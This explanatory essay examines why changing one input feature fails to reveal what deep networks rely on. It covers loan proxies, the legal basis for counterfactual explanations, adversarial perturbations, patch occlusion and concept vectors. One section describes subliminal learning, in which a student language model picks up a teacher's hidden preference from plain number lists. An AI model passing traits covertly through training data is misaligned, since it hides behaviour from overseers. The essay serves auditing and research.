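# Why changing one feature at a time often fails to explain a deep network

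## The single-feature test and the four assumptions it rests on

A single-feature test checks whether an automated decision depends on a particular property of the case. An auditor takes the original input, such as a loan application, changes only one property, such as the applicant's recorded race, and runs the system again. If the decision changes, the property made a difference. The test is also called single-feature counterfactual probing, "counterfactual" because the auditor wants to know what would have happened if one fact had been different. Social scientists have long tested human employers in much the same way, by sending out pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

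The model is a function f that turns an input x, a list of values (x₁, …, xₙ), into an output f(x). The auditor replaces one value in the list to get x′, then compares f(x) with f(x′). If the outputs are the same, the test gives a null result.

A "feature" here means any property of the input that can affect the output, whether or not people have a word for it. This is broader than the everyday sense of a column in a spreadsheet, and much of the trouble with the test comes from the difference between the two. The difference is small when the input is a short list of labelled values, but it can be very large for deep networks, which are now common.

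A neural network is made of many small calculations called units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and a deep network has many of them. The first layer takes the network's input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them over many labelled examples to bring the outputs closer to the labels. Together, the activations at a layer are the network's representation of the input at that layer.

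A photograph enters the network as pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore contains 150,528 numbers, none of which is labelled "race" or "age". An auditor can easily change one pixel, but the effect of a single pixel wouldn't matter to a court. To change the apparent age of a face, the auditor has to change thousands of pixels together, and someone has to decide how to change them.

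### A loan example

Take a system small enough to work by hand. It has three inputs: income and repayment history, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and a flag that is 1 for members of one racial group and 0 for everybody else. The score is

score = 0.4 × income + 0.5 × history − 0.3 × flag

and the system approves any application that scores 0.5 or more. (This is a single unit of the kind just described, with a cut-off at the end.) Anyone who can read the formula can see the bias, since membership of the group costs 0.3 points. But suppose the auditor cannot read it, and can only submit applications and look at the decisions.

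| Income | History | Flag at 1 | Flag at 0 | Test on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.35, refused | 0.65, approved | positive |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60, approved | 0.90, approved | null |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10, refused | 0.40, refused | null |

The test works as intended for the applicant in the top row. She belongs to the group, the system refuses her, and with the flag at 0 it would have approved her. The applicant with a perfect record gets the loan either way, so the auditor sees no change, even though the system took the same 0.3 points off his score as off hers. A null result shows only that the flag was not enough to change this applicant's decision, not that the system ignores the flag.

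The flag decides the outcome only when 0.4 × income + 0.5 × history is at least 0.5 and below 0.8. If incomes and histories were spread evenly and independently over their scales, this would be true of 37.5% of applicants. Whatever their flag, the system would refuse another 60% and approve the remaining 2.5%. An auditor who tested one applicant at random would therefore have only a 37.5% chance of catching a system that penalises every member of the group.

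The auditor can easily fix this by asking for the score instead of the decision, or by testing many applicants. Changing the flag moves the score by 0.3 for every applicant because the formula is a plain sum, in which the flag has the same effect whatever the other values are. In a deep network, a feature's effect may depend on the other values.

### Two other methods with similar names

People often confuse the single-feature test with the method that *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed for explaining decisions to the people they affect. In the paper's opening example, an applicant who earned £30,000 a year was refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. The general form of the explanation is that the system returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned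 a different score if those variables had had other values and all the others had stayed the same. Ideally the explanation changes the values as little as possible, so that it describes what philosophers call the closest possible world in which the outcome is different.

Wachter and colleagues reverse the single-feature test. They choose an output and look for a small change that produces it, whereas an auditor running a single-feature test chooses the change and observes the output. The change they look for may involve several variables at once. For instance, they suggest calculating a change of income together with a change of career, so that the result describes a situation the applicant could actually be in.

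The refused applicant in the top row shows why the difference matters. She needs another 0.15 points, which she would get if her repayment history rose from 0.5 to 0.8. Switching her race flag from 1 to 0 would also get her the loan, but it is a bigger change if distance is simply the difference between the old value and the new one. A search for the nearest change would therefore find that she would have had the loan with a history of 0.8. That is true and useful to her, but it doesn't mention race. Wachter and colleagues warn that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to report, recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, and leave open how to measure distance. An auditor who wants to know about the effect of race needs to change the race flag.

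The word "probing" can also cause confusion. Auditors and lawyers use it to mean submitting varied inputs to a system and watching the outputs. Deep-learning researchers more often use it to mean training a small extra classifier to predict some property, such as a patient's sex, from the activations at one of the network's layers. If the classifier succeeds, the activations carry information about sex, but the network's output may not depend on that information. A single-feature test checks whether the output depends on a feature, and an auditor can run one without seeing any activations.

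### Why the test appeals to lawyers

The fullest legal argument for the test comes from a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened at Harvard. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) starts from the explanations that the law requires of people. A person has to explain whether and how certain factors affected the outcome, not describe what their neurons did. According to the paper, an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently or two different-looking cases came out the same.

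An explanation that answers these has to be local, meaning that it explains this decision and not the system's behaviour in general. One person may be refused a loan because of payment history and another because of income. The explanation also has to be what they call counterfactually faithful. If a bank tells someone that it refused her because of her income, and her income then rises, she can reasonably expect the loan. They limit this expectation to related cases, since nobody would expect an explanation about a frail, elderly patient to apply to a young one with cancer.

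The paper points out that neither property requires a look inside the system. To test whether race played an improper part in a loan decision, one can submit variations of the original application in which only race differs. If the outcomes differ too, one can reasonably argue that race played a role, and if that role was inappropriate, this is a legally sufficient explanation. The company may want to find out whether the training data or the algorithm was at fault, but the legal explanation does not require this. Because nobody has to look inside the system, the company keeps its trade secrets, which removes one of the standard objections to asking for explanations.

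The test can show that race made a difference, but not whether its influence was "inappropriate". Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of college admissions, where race had both proper and improper uses under US law as it stood in 2017.

They also propose treating the explanation as a system separate from the model, so that a regulator can measure how faithful it is. The explanation system takes the same input as the model and makes its own prediction by a rule that people can read. The regulator changes the input slightly, for example by changing a person's race, and checks whether the two predictions still agree. Repeating this many times shows how often the explanation is faithful and identifies the cases where it isn't. A law could then require explanations in some proportion of cases, or in certain contexts, instead of always.

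European law has since moved towards explanations of this kind, without quite requiring them. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held otherwise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The information the agency later gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The court held that the GDPR gives someone in her position a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither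 is sufficiently concise and intelligible.

The Court of Justice of the European Union wrote that, for profiling of this sort, the Viennese court that had referred the case "could" find it enough to tell her how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. The judgment permits this kind of explanation as one example, but does not require anyone to run a single-feature test. It also does not limit the variation to one item, so a counterfactual that changed several of her details would fit the wording just as well. A company that claims trade secrets must still give the material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

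Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand that the organisation using the system clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention varying the inputs. It applies to most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services.

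The annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which this right applies, and the amendments that the EU passed in July did not change the article. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027. Those sections contain the rules on which systems count as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out. For sixteen months, people therefore have a right to explanations about high-risk systems while the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not yet apply, and it is hard to say what they could get under Article 86 in that time. The amended Act also largely exempts operators of high-risk systems that are on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless the design changes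 significantly afterwards, which may narrow the right further. In any case, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. For a refusal like the one in the Austrian case, the GDPR looks like the stronger legal basis for now.

### The four assumptions

The argument for the test is convincing for a loan system with a column marked "race". Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that not every system is like this, and the difficulties they describe reveal most of the test's assumptions.

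The test assumes that somebody can name the feature. Researchers describe converting raw inputs, such as pixel values, into terms such as age or gender as a key technical challenge. A clinical system may take in tens of thousands of variables, while a doctor uses one word, such as sepsis, for many of them together. The researchers propose training the system to map its inputs to the relevant terms, which generally takes large amounts of data that record both the raw input and the term. This can work for sepsis, but not for a feature that nobody has a term for.

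The auditor must also be able to change the feature alone. In the loan example, that means replacing a 1 with a 0, though other columns may act as proxies for race and carry the same information. The authors write that testing for gender discrimination in a security system that takes images of faces would need a second face similar to the first in every way except gender. They count this among the things that "will require some work" and do not say how to make such a face or how to check that only gender had changed.

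The test also requires someone to think of testing the feature. Doshi-Velez and colleagues are most worried about this in litigation, where the list of relevant terms often emerges only after the event. On their account, an AI system cannot refine its explanation afterwards without additional training data, whereas a human witness can answer a new question on the spot. If a data set doesn't record people's ages, nobody can identify what stands in for age in it. They suggest that a court can draw inferences against the party that should have had the information, the two sides can agree on an acceptable substitute, or an engineer may be able to train one quickly. These fallbacks help only after someone has raised the matter, so they don't address features that nobody thinks of.

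The last assumption is that changing a feature alone will reveal its role. This assumption is the easiest to overlook, and it matches none of the difficulties the authors list. It already failed for the applicant with the perfect record, because the flag lowered his score without changing the decision. It can also fail when two features are each enough for a refusal, since changing only one of them still results in a refusal.

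When all four assumptions hold, a positive result shows that the decision depended on the feature in this applicant's case. Had the flag been 0 and everything else the same, the system would have approved her. Anyone can check this by running the same two inputs again. But race wasn't the only thing that mattered in this sense, since a better repayment history would also have got her the loan. Nor does the result show how often the flag decides other people's applications. That takes statistics over many decisions, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that some kinds of discrimination may only show up in aggregate, while aggregate evidence cannot show who is to blame for a particular refusal.

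A null result depends more on the assumptions than a positive result does. An auditor who gets a positive result has thought of a feature and found that the change made a difference, so the main remaining worry is whether something else changed with it. A null result is much weaker evidence. The auditor may have tested the wrong feature because the right one had no name or occurred to nobody, or may have tested the right one in a case where its role did not show.

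## Features that people cannot see or name

An auditor who wants to know whether race affected a loan decision starts with a named feature. A photograph may come with no named features, only pixel values, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 of them. People explain decisions about photographs in terms of hair, glasses or lighting, each of which is a pattern across many pixels. A network can also respond to patterns that none of these words describe.

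People can see and name some features, such as glasses or grey hair. The single-feature test in its usual form covers only these human-discernible features.

People can see other features but have no word for them. Most of us can tell that two strangers are sisters without knowing how, and many people could sort old holiday photographs by decade from the look of the colours. An auditor can still work with a feature like this by collecting some pictures that have it and some that don't.

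Other features are invisible to people. A philosophy paper, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), suggests that human eyes may not be sharp enough to see them, or that the pattern may be spread so widely over the image that nobody can grasp it as one thing. An auditor cannot name such a feature or pick out examples of it by eye. The networks that recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, which a later section discusses, may depend on such features.

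### Changes too small to see

Much of the evidence for unseen features comes from adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes calculated to make a model give the wrong output. The usual method needs access to the network's weights. For each of the input's 150,528 numbers, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering it slightly would push the output towards the answer they want. They then move every number a small step in that direction and repeat, keeping each within a fixed distance of its original value.

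The steps add up because there are so many of them. Suppose an image classifier were a plain weighted sum, like the loan formula, with 150,528 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1 and weights of either +0.001 or −0.001. Changing one input from 0 to 1 moves the score by 0.001. But if the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every other input, each by just 1/255 (one step on the usual scale for storing colours), the score moves by about 0.59. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.0015. Many deep networks behave roughly like a weighted sum over very small changes. An auditor who tried one pixel at a time, or random speckle, would probably find no effect, even in a network that calculated speckle could fool.

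In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. The network classified 94.1% of unaltered test images correctly. When the researchers allowed each colour value to change by up to 3 steps out of 255, accuracy fell to 3.7%.

This is a serious problem for the smallest-change explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. In a photograph, the smallest change that alters the output is usually a faint speckle. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, point out that searching for the smallest change can return an image with no substantive alteration. The explanation would be true, since the output would have been different, but the applicant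 would see two pictures that seem identical. Asking the search to change as few pixels as possible doesn't help much either because, as they note, it rules out simple changes such as different lighting, which affects every pixel.

As image classifiers have become more accurate, the smallest change to an image that flips their answer has not become easier to interpret. In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, Feng, Linsley and colleagues measured this change for networks of varying accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The more accurate networks needed a larger change, but it had less to do with the parts of the image that people use to recognise the object. Two training methods made the change both larger and more closely related to those parts. One of them, which trains the network to attend to the same parts of an image as people do, did so without losing accuracy.

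### Training on labels that look wrong

These results don't show whether a network uses invisible patterns when it classifies ordinary photographs. The speckle might exploit a flaw that has no effect when the speckle is absent. In 2019 a group at MIT designed an experiment to distinguish between the two possibilities.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, so it tends to point towards the right class. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small for people to notice.

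They then built a training set in which only non-robust features pointed to the label. For each training image, such as a cat, they chose another class, such as dog. They added a small perturbation that made an existing network classify the image as a dog, and changed its label to "dog". To a person, the result looks like a cat with the wrong label. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

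In one version they chose the new class at random for each image. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that every cat became a dog, for example. They ran both on CIFAR-10 and on a restricted version of ImageNet, with these accuracies on ordinary test images:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
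| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most convincing because everything visible in that training set points to the wrong class. Anyone who learned from what they could see would learn to call cats dogs, and would get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. The network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also predicts the class of real photographs.

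The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test the result. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had been sceptical but independently rewrote the experiment and got it to work, and that there were no failed replications.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of visible features. To test this, he trained a simple classifier using only features that he could prove were robust. On the randomly labelled set it reached 23.5% accuracy, well above guessing, so some of the 63.3% may come from visible features. On the set with the fixed rule it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The objection therefore weakens the 63.3% result but not the more important result from the fixed-rule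 set.

Another worry is that the new network simply copied the old one. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn to classify real images from another model's mistakes. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that features pass from one network to the other, but argues that this helps on ordinary photographs only if the features really predict the class. The new network can also have a different design from the old one, which rules out copying its weights.

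Nakkiran constructed adversarial images from which a new network could learn nothing useful about real photographs, so some perturbations just exploit flaws in one network. The MIT group replied that this was consistent with their claim, which was that fixing such flaws would not be enough because useful non-robust features also exist.

### How far the result goes

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and got accuracies of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. To distinguish predictive features from flaws, they also ran images altered to fool one network through four others, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. If an alteration also shifts the other networks' outputs, it probably changes something that predicts the class in the data. Otherwise, it probably relies on a quirk of the first network.

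With a limit of 3 steps out of 255, 39.6% of the successful alterations moved the other networks' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. With a limit of 8 steps, only 0.2% did. So weak attacks often exploit quirks, while stronger ones mostly change predictive features. The authors warn that there is probably no sharp line between quirks and predictive features, and their networks were small by current standards.

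Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that non-robust features should be called features. They built training sets from either robust or non-robust features and tried several ways of learning from them. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained with labels on non-robust features kept 64.5% of the accuracy it would have had with ordinary images. A method that learns without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, kept only 7.4%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 77.5%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That may well be right, but if an auditor's classifier was trained with labels, the shortcuts would still affect its decisions.

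Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a different explanation. A network may represent more features than it has units at a layer, so its features have to overlap. An attacker can then nudge many unrelated features slightly, and because of the overlap, these small changes add up to a large change in the feature that decides the output. The speckle may therefore be a side effect of how the network stores ordinary features. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis showed that the amount of overlap and the ease of attack each affect the other. In a real image classifier, they could test only one direction of this effect, and only through an indirect measure of overlap. Even if they are right, the smallest change that flips the output is still a speckle that means nothing to a person.

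Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the invisible features before training. They rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images with correct labels. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, an ordinary network trained on the rebuilt images kept 42.2% accuracy under attacks of 3 steps, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the originals. But at 8 steps it kept only 2.0%, whereas adversarial training gave 61.6%. Their measurements suggest that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features. However, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 94.1% to 87.8%.

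Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on non-robust features, their explanations can't be expected to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. In their view, the developer has to deal with the problem during training. An auditor usually receives a finished model and so can't do this.

### Current vision models

Many current vision models learn without class labels. The evidence so far suggests that they are still sensitive to changes people cannot see, although the result of Li and colleagues might give some hope that they would be less so. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) covers CLIP and DINO, two widely used families of models that turn an image into a list of numbers for other systems to use. Imperceptible changes easily upset similarity judgements based on the standard versions of these models,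 but adversarially trained versions held up much better.

Ordinary image edits can also disrupt a model, even though nobody calculated them to do so. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta with nine types of everyday edit, such as JPEG compression and changes to brightness or contrast. They found that the models were generally not robust to these edits, which also reduced the accuracy of classifiers that used the models' output. Additional training made the models more robust without making them less useful.

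An auditor cannot assume that a model ignores what a person cannot see just because its vision resembles a person's in other respects. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2026) found only a weak correlation between robustness to attack and average similarity to human vision, although some individual measures of similarity predicted robustness well. An earlier version of the work, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), reports results for 144 models.

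These studies show that current models are sensitive to changes that people ignore or cannot see. This is a weaker finding than the one from the relabelled training sets for the older networks, because a model's output can be sensitive to a pattern that the model doesn't use to classify ordinary images.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Text can also carry information that people cannot see in it. The best-known example, subliminal learning, concerns a model's training data rather than the input to a single decision, so it is only analogous to the image results.

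*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researchers instruct a language model, the "teacher", to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they train a second model, the "student", on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. In some cases, when asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats much more often than it did before this training.

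Nief and colleagues repeated this with several animals. In one test, wolves came up in 8.9% of the answers from Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, before training. After Qwen was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, they came up in up to 50.4%, even though a reader would see no reference to wolves in the numbers.

The signal appears to lie in a small number of places. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect depends on the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different tokens. Leaving these positions out of the training mostly removed the effect. To pick up the preference from the numbers, the student also has to start from the same base model as the teacher, whereas in the image experiments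 networks of different designs could learn from the same perturbations.

The effect is also fragile. When Nief and colleagues left out Qwen's standard opening instruction at test time, the wolf figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. They had trained the student with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The effect grew and then shrank as they allowed a more complex correction, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They regard the effect as an artefact of LoRA. But Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models, so it is hard to say whether the same explanation applies.

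Someone checking a student model may not know which preference to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined 30 traits and found that related traits transfer in clusters, although how much any single trait transferred varied a lot. A preference that nobody gave the teacher could therefore appear in the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* proposes looking for acquired traits by comparing the student's LoRA correction with directions that represent particular words. This method works without access to the training data but requires words to compare with.

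### Covering the image one patch at a time

An auditor who has no name for a feature can still try to locate it. In the simplest method, patch occlusion, the auditor divides the image into squares and covers them one at a time, usually with plain grey, running the model each time and recording how far the score falls. The squares that cause the largest falls when covered are the parts of the image that mattered most.

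Covering the image one square at a time replaces 150,528 meaningless numbers with a manageable set of features that nobody has to name. But the auditor has to choose the size of the squares, and the answer can depend on that choice. Suppose a zebra classifier is given a 224 by 224 photograph in which the animal fills the lower left quarter. The classifier gives 0.3 points for a dark ear tip, which fits inside a single 16 by 16 square, and another 0.7 points for stripes if at least half of the animal is visible. The uncovered photograph scores 1.0.

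| Patch size | Number of tests | Largest fall in score | What the map suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 196 | 0.3 | Only the ear matters |
| 56 × 56 | 16 | 0.3 | Only the area around the ear matters |
| 112 × 112 | 4 | 1.0 | The whole animal matters |

Small patches never cover enough of the stripes to affect the score, so the auditor misses the feature that contributes most. The largest patch shows that something else about the animal matters, but it can't separate the effect of the ear from that of the stripes. Each of the three maps accurately records what happened when the auditor covered those squares. The auditor should try several sizes, but then has to decide how to interpret maps that disagree. Lighting and colour casts are even harder to find with patches because they have no particular location.

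Covering a patch of an image removes every feature in it, including those people cannot see. If the score falls when an auditor covers an eye, the model may have been using a fine pattern in the same pixels rather than the eye itself. The fall may also partly reflect the grey square used as the cover, because a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike the images the model was trained on.

### Giving the audit a vocabulary

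Another approach is to use labelled examples to define the concepts that people care about. An auditor who wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras collects some striped pictures and some random ones, and records the network's activations at one layer for both sets. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector for stripes is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the activations from the striped pictures.

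So far this is probing in the deep-learning sense, and shows only that the activations carry information about stripes. The next step checks whether the output depends on it. For a zebra photograph with activations a, let h(a) be the network's zebra score, and let v be the concept vector. The auditor calculates

S = ∇h(a) · v

which is the rate at which the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of stripes. The symbol ∇h(a) stands for the list of rates at which the score changes with each activation.

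Suppose there are only two activations and v is (0.6, 0.8). For one photograph, the zebra score rises by 2 for each unit of the first activation and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. Then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations slightly toward "stripes" would raise the score. For another photograph the rates might be 0.5 and −1, giving S = −0.5. The full method, known as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), reports the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive, so 80 out of 100 gives 0.8. Any two sets of pictures will produce some vector, so a careful auditor repeats the calculation with vectors from random sets to see whether 0.8 is unusual.

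TCAV defines a concept by examples, so an auditor who can sort photographs by the look of a particular decade can make a vector for that look without being able to describe it. This is an advance for features that people can see but not name. It does not help with features that they cannot see, because nobody can sort pictures by those. TCAV also tests only the concepts that someone supplies. If it gives a high result for stripes, the network could also be relying on a texture that people cannot see, and the calculation would not reveal this. The examples can also mislead. If most of the striped pictures are brightly lit, the vector will point partly towards bright light.

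Goldwasser and Hooker similarly use labels to describe what changed between an original photograph and an altered version with a different output. They trained predictors for attributes such as smiling, glasses and lipstick, and compared the predictions for the two pictures. They demonstrated this on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with such labels. An auditor can learn from the comparison that the altered face smiles more, but can't use it to identify a change for which the collection has no label.

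Concept bottleneck models are designed to use concepts that people have named. The first stage turns an image into scores for these concepts, and the second makes the decision from those scores alone. A model that assesses photographs of moles might score "irregular border" and "more than one colour" and calculate a risk from the two. An auditor can then change one score, keep the other fixed and see whether the decision changes, much as with the race flag in the loan example.

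That makes the single-feature test possible again, but developers have to choose the concepts in advance and label many training images with them. If the list leaves out something useful, the model may become less accurate. The scores can also contain information that their names don't describe. For example, the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 for "irregular border" might depend on which camera took the picture, and the second stage could use that information.

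The first stage is also usually a deep network that takes pixels as input, so it can respond to the same features that people cannot see as any other image classifier. If a faint speckle raised the score for "irregular border" from 0.2 to 0.9, the second stage would treat the mole as having an irregular border, even if it looked perfectly round in the photograph.

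## Changing one feature and nothing else

After naming a feature, an auditor still has to change it without changing anything else. Even in a table of labelled values, another entry may carry the same information, in which case the test misses the model's reliance on that information. In a sentence or a photograph, removing a feature can damage the input so badly that the output mostly reflects the damage. And when the feature is race or gender, people disagree about what counts as changing nothing else.

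### Proxies

Suppose the lender in the loan example removes race from the formula and uses a postcode flag instead:

score = 0.4 × income + 0.5 × history − 0.3 × postcode flag

The flag is 1 for 90% of group A and 10% of group B. The application form still records race, but the formula doesn't use it. An auditor who switches the recorded race sees no change in any applicant's decision. Checking the score instead no longer helps, because the score doesn't change either.

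Yet the flag lowers the scores of group A by an average of 0.27 points and those of group B by 0.03. If the two groups have the same incomes and histories, their average scores differ by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The original race flag made a difference of 0.3, so the postcode preserves four-fifths of it. If incomes and histories are spread evenly over their scales, as before, the system approves 40% of the applicants whose flag is 0 and 2.5% of those whose flag is 1. It therefore approves about 6% of group A and 36% of group B.

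The postcode is a proxy for race. An auditor who thinks to change the postcode will see the score move by 0.3, but this shows only that the system uses postcodes, which the lender may have reasons for other than race. To connect the result with race, the auditor has to know how many people of each race live in the flagged areas, which means knowing the applicants' race.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that an AI system can use someone's race without being told it, because it can easily reconstruct such facts from other data. People tend to assume that a decision-maker can't do this. Shopping patterns and records of healthcare use can each reveal a person's age, gender and socio-economic status. They conclude that the law must allow companies to collect the protected information, but only for checking the system. If the information could be used for other purposes, an employee could look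 up an applicant's race and combine it with a recommendation from a system that had passed its audit.

A proxy can also be spread over many columns. Suppose the lender replaces the postcode flag with ten shopping habits. Each habit lowers the score by 0.03 points and is as common in each group as the flagged postcodes were. The average gap is still 0.24, but changing any one habit moves the score by only 0.03 and will rarely change a decision. A deep network can combine hundreds of weak signals like these, and its developers may never notice that the combination tracks race.

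### When removing a feature damages the input

The postcode flag has two ordinary values, so an auditor can swap one for the other. A word in a sentence or a patch of a photograph has no obvious alternative value, so auditors often delete the word or cover the patch with a grey square. The resulting input is off-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, and the output may be poor evidence of how the model normally behaves.

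In 2021, Hase, Xie and Bansal argued in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the real problem with replacing words in a model's input is how people interpret the result. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. But when the changed input is unlike anything in that data, the output depends heavily on things nobody wanted to test, such as the random weights that training started from. The usual worry is different: that nobody can tell whether the output changed because the input lost information or because it looked odd. Hase, Xie and Bansal say there is no such ambiguity for one particular trained model, because the output changed when somebody replaced the words.

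Their simplest example is a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, an auditor replaces it with a special mask token. Every input then becomes the same lone mask, which never appeared in the training data for this task. Suppose the model gives "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive and happens to give the mask 0.5. The word's importance is then 0.45. A model trained from different random weights might give the mask 0.9, which would make the importance 0.05, even if both models treated "excellent" identically.

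To find out how much the method of removal matters, Hase and colleagues trained two language models of the time, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks: judging how one sentence bears on another, and judging whether film reviews are positive. They trained each model ten times from different random seeds. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, in five ways:

- replacing each one with the mask token
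- deleting it, so that the text gets shorter
- replacing the numbers that represent it with zeros
- blocking the model's later layers from using it
- averaging the model's output over plausible substitutes from another language model

The researchers used the fall in accuracy to measure how unfamiliar the damaged text was to the model. Masking and blocking worked best. With BERT on film reviews, zeros were up to 10.45 points worse than masks. Plausible substitutes were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because they should produce the most natural sentences. Accuracy may be a poor measure of unfamiliarity here, because a plausible substitute can also reverse the meaning of a review. Either way, two auditors who removed the same words by different methods could reach different conclusions.

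The proposed remedy is to train the model on damaged inputs so that they are familiar. The researchers added a second copy of each training text, with most of its tokens removed at random and the same label. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets. Accuracy on damaged text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of removal method then made almost no difference.

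Retraining also changed how important the words appeared to be. One standard measure is how far the model's confidence falls when an auditor removes the words that supposedly matter. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing the words that a random search identified as most important lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in the ordinary models and 31.6 in the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to the unfamiliar inputs, but training on cut-down texts may also have taught the retrained models to manage with fewer words. As with adversarial training, only a developer can apply the remedy, because an auditor who retrained the model would no longer be testing the one that made the decision.

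Researchers working with images increasingly replace a feature with something realistic, but this does not remove the problem completely. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, point out that a classifier's output can have small local irregularities even among realistic images, so a search for the smallest realistic change may just find one of these irregularities. They train a smoother copy of the classifier to guide the search, then check the result on the original. They care more about whether a picture correctly reveals what the classifier responds to than about how good it looks.

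### A face "similar in every way except for gender"

Someone also has to decide what a realistic replacement should look like. Suppose an auditor making the second face that Doshi-Velez and colleagues called for starts with a photograph of a woman with long hair, lipstick and a narrow jaw. If the auditor changes only the jaw, the result may be a man with long hair and lipstick, who is unlike most of the men in a typical training set. If the auditor also changes the hair and lipstick, a positive result might be due to the lipstick.

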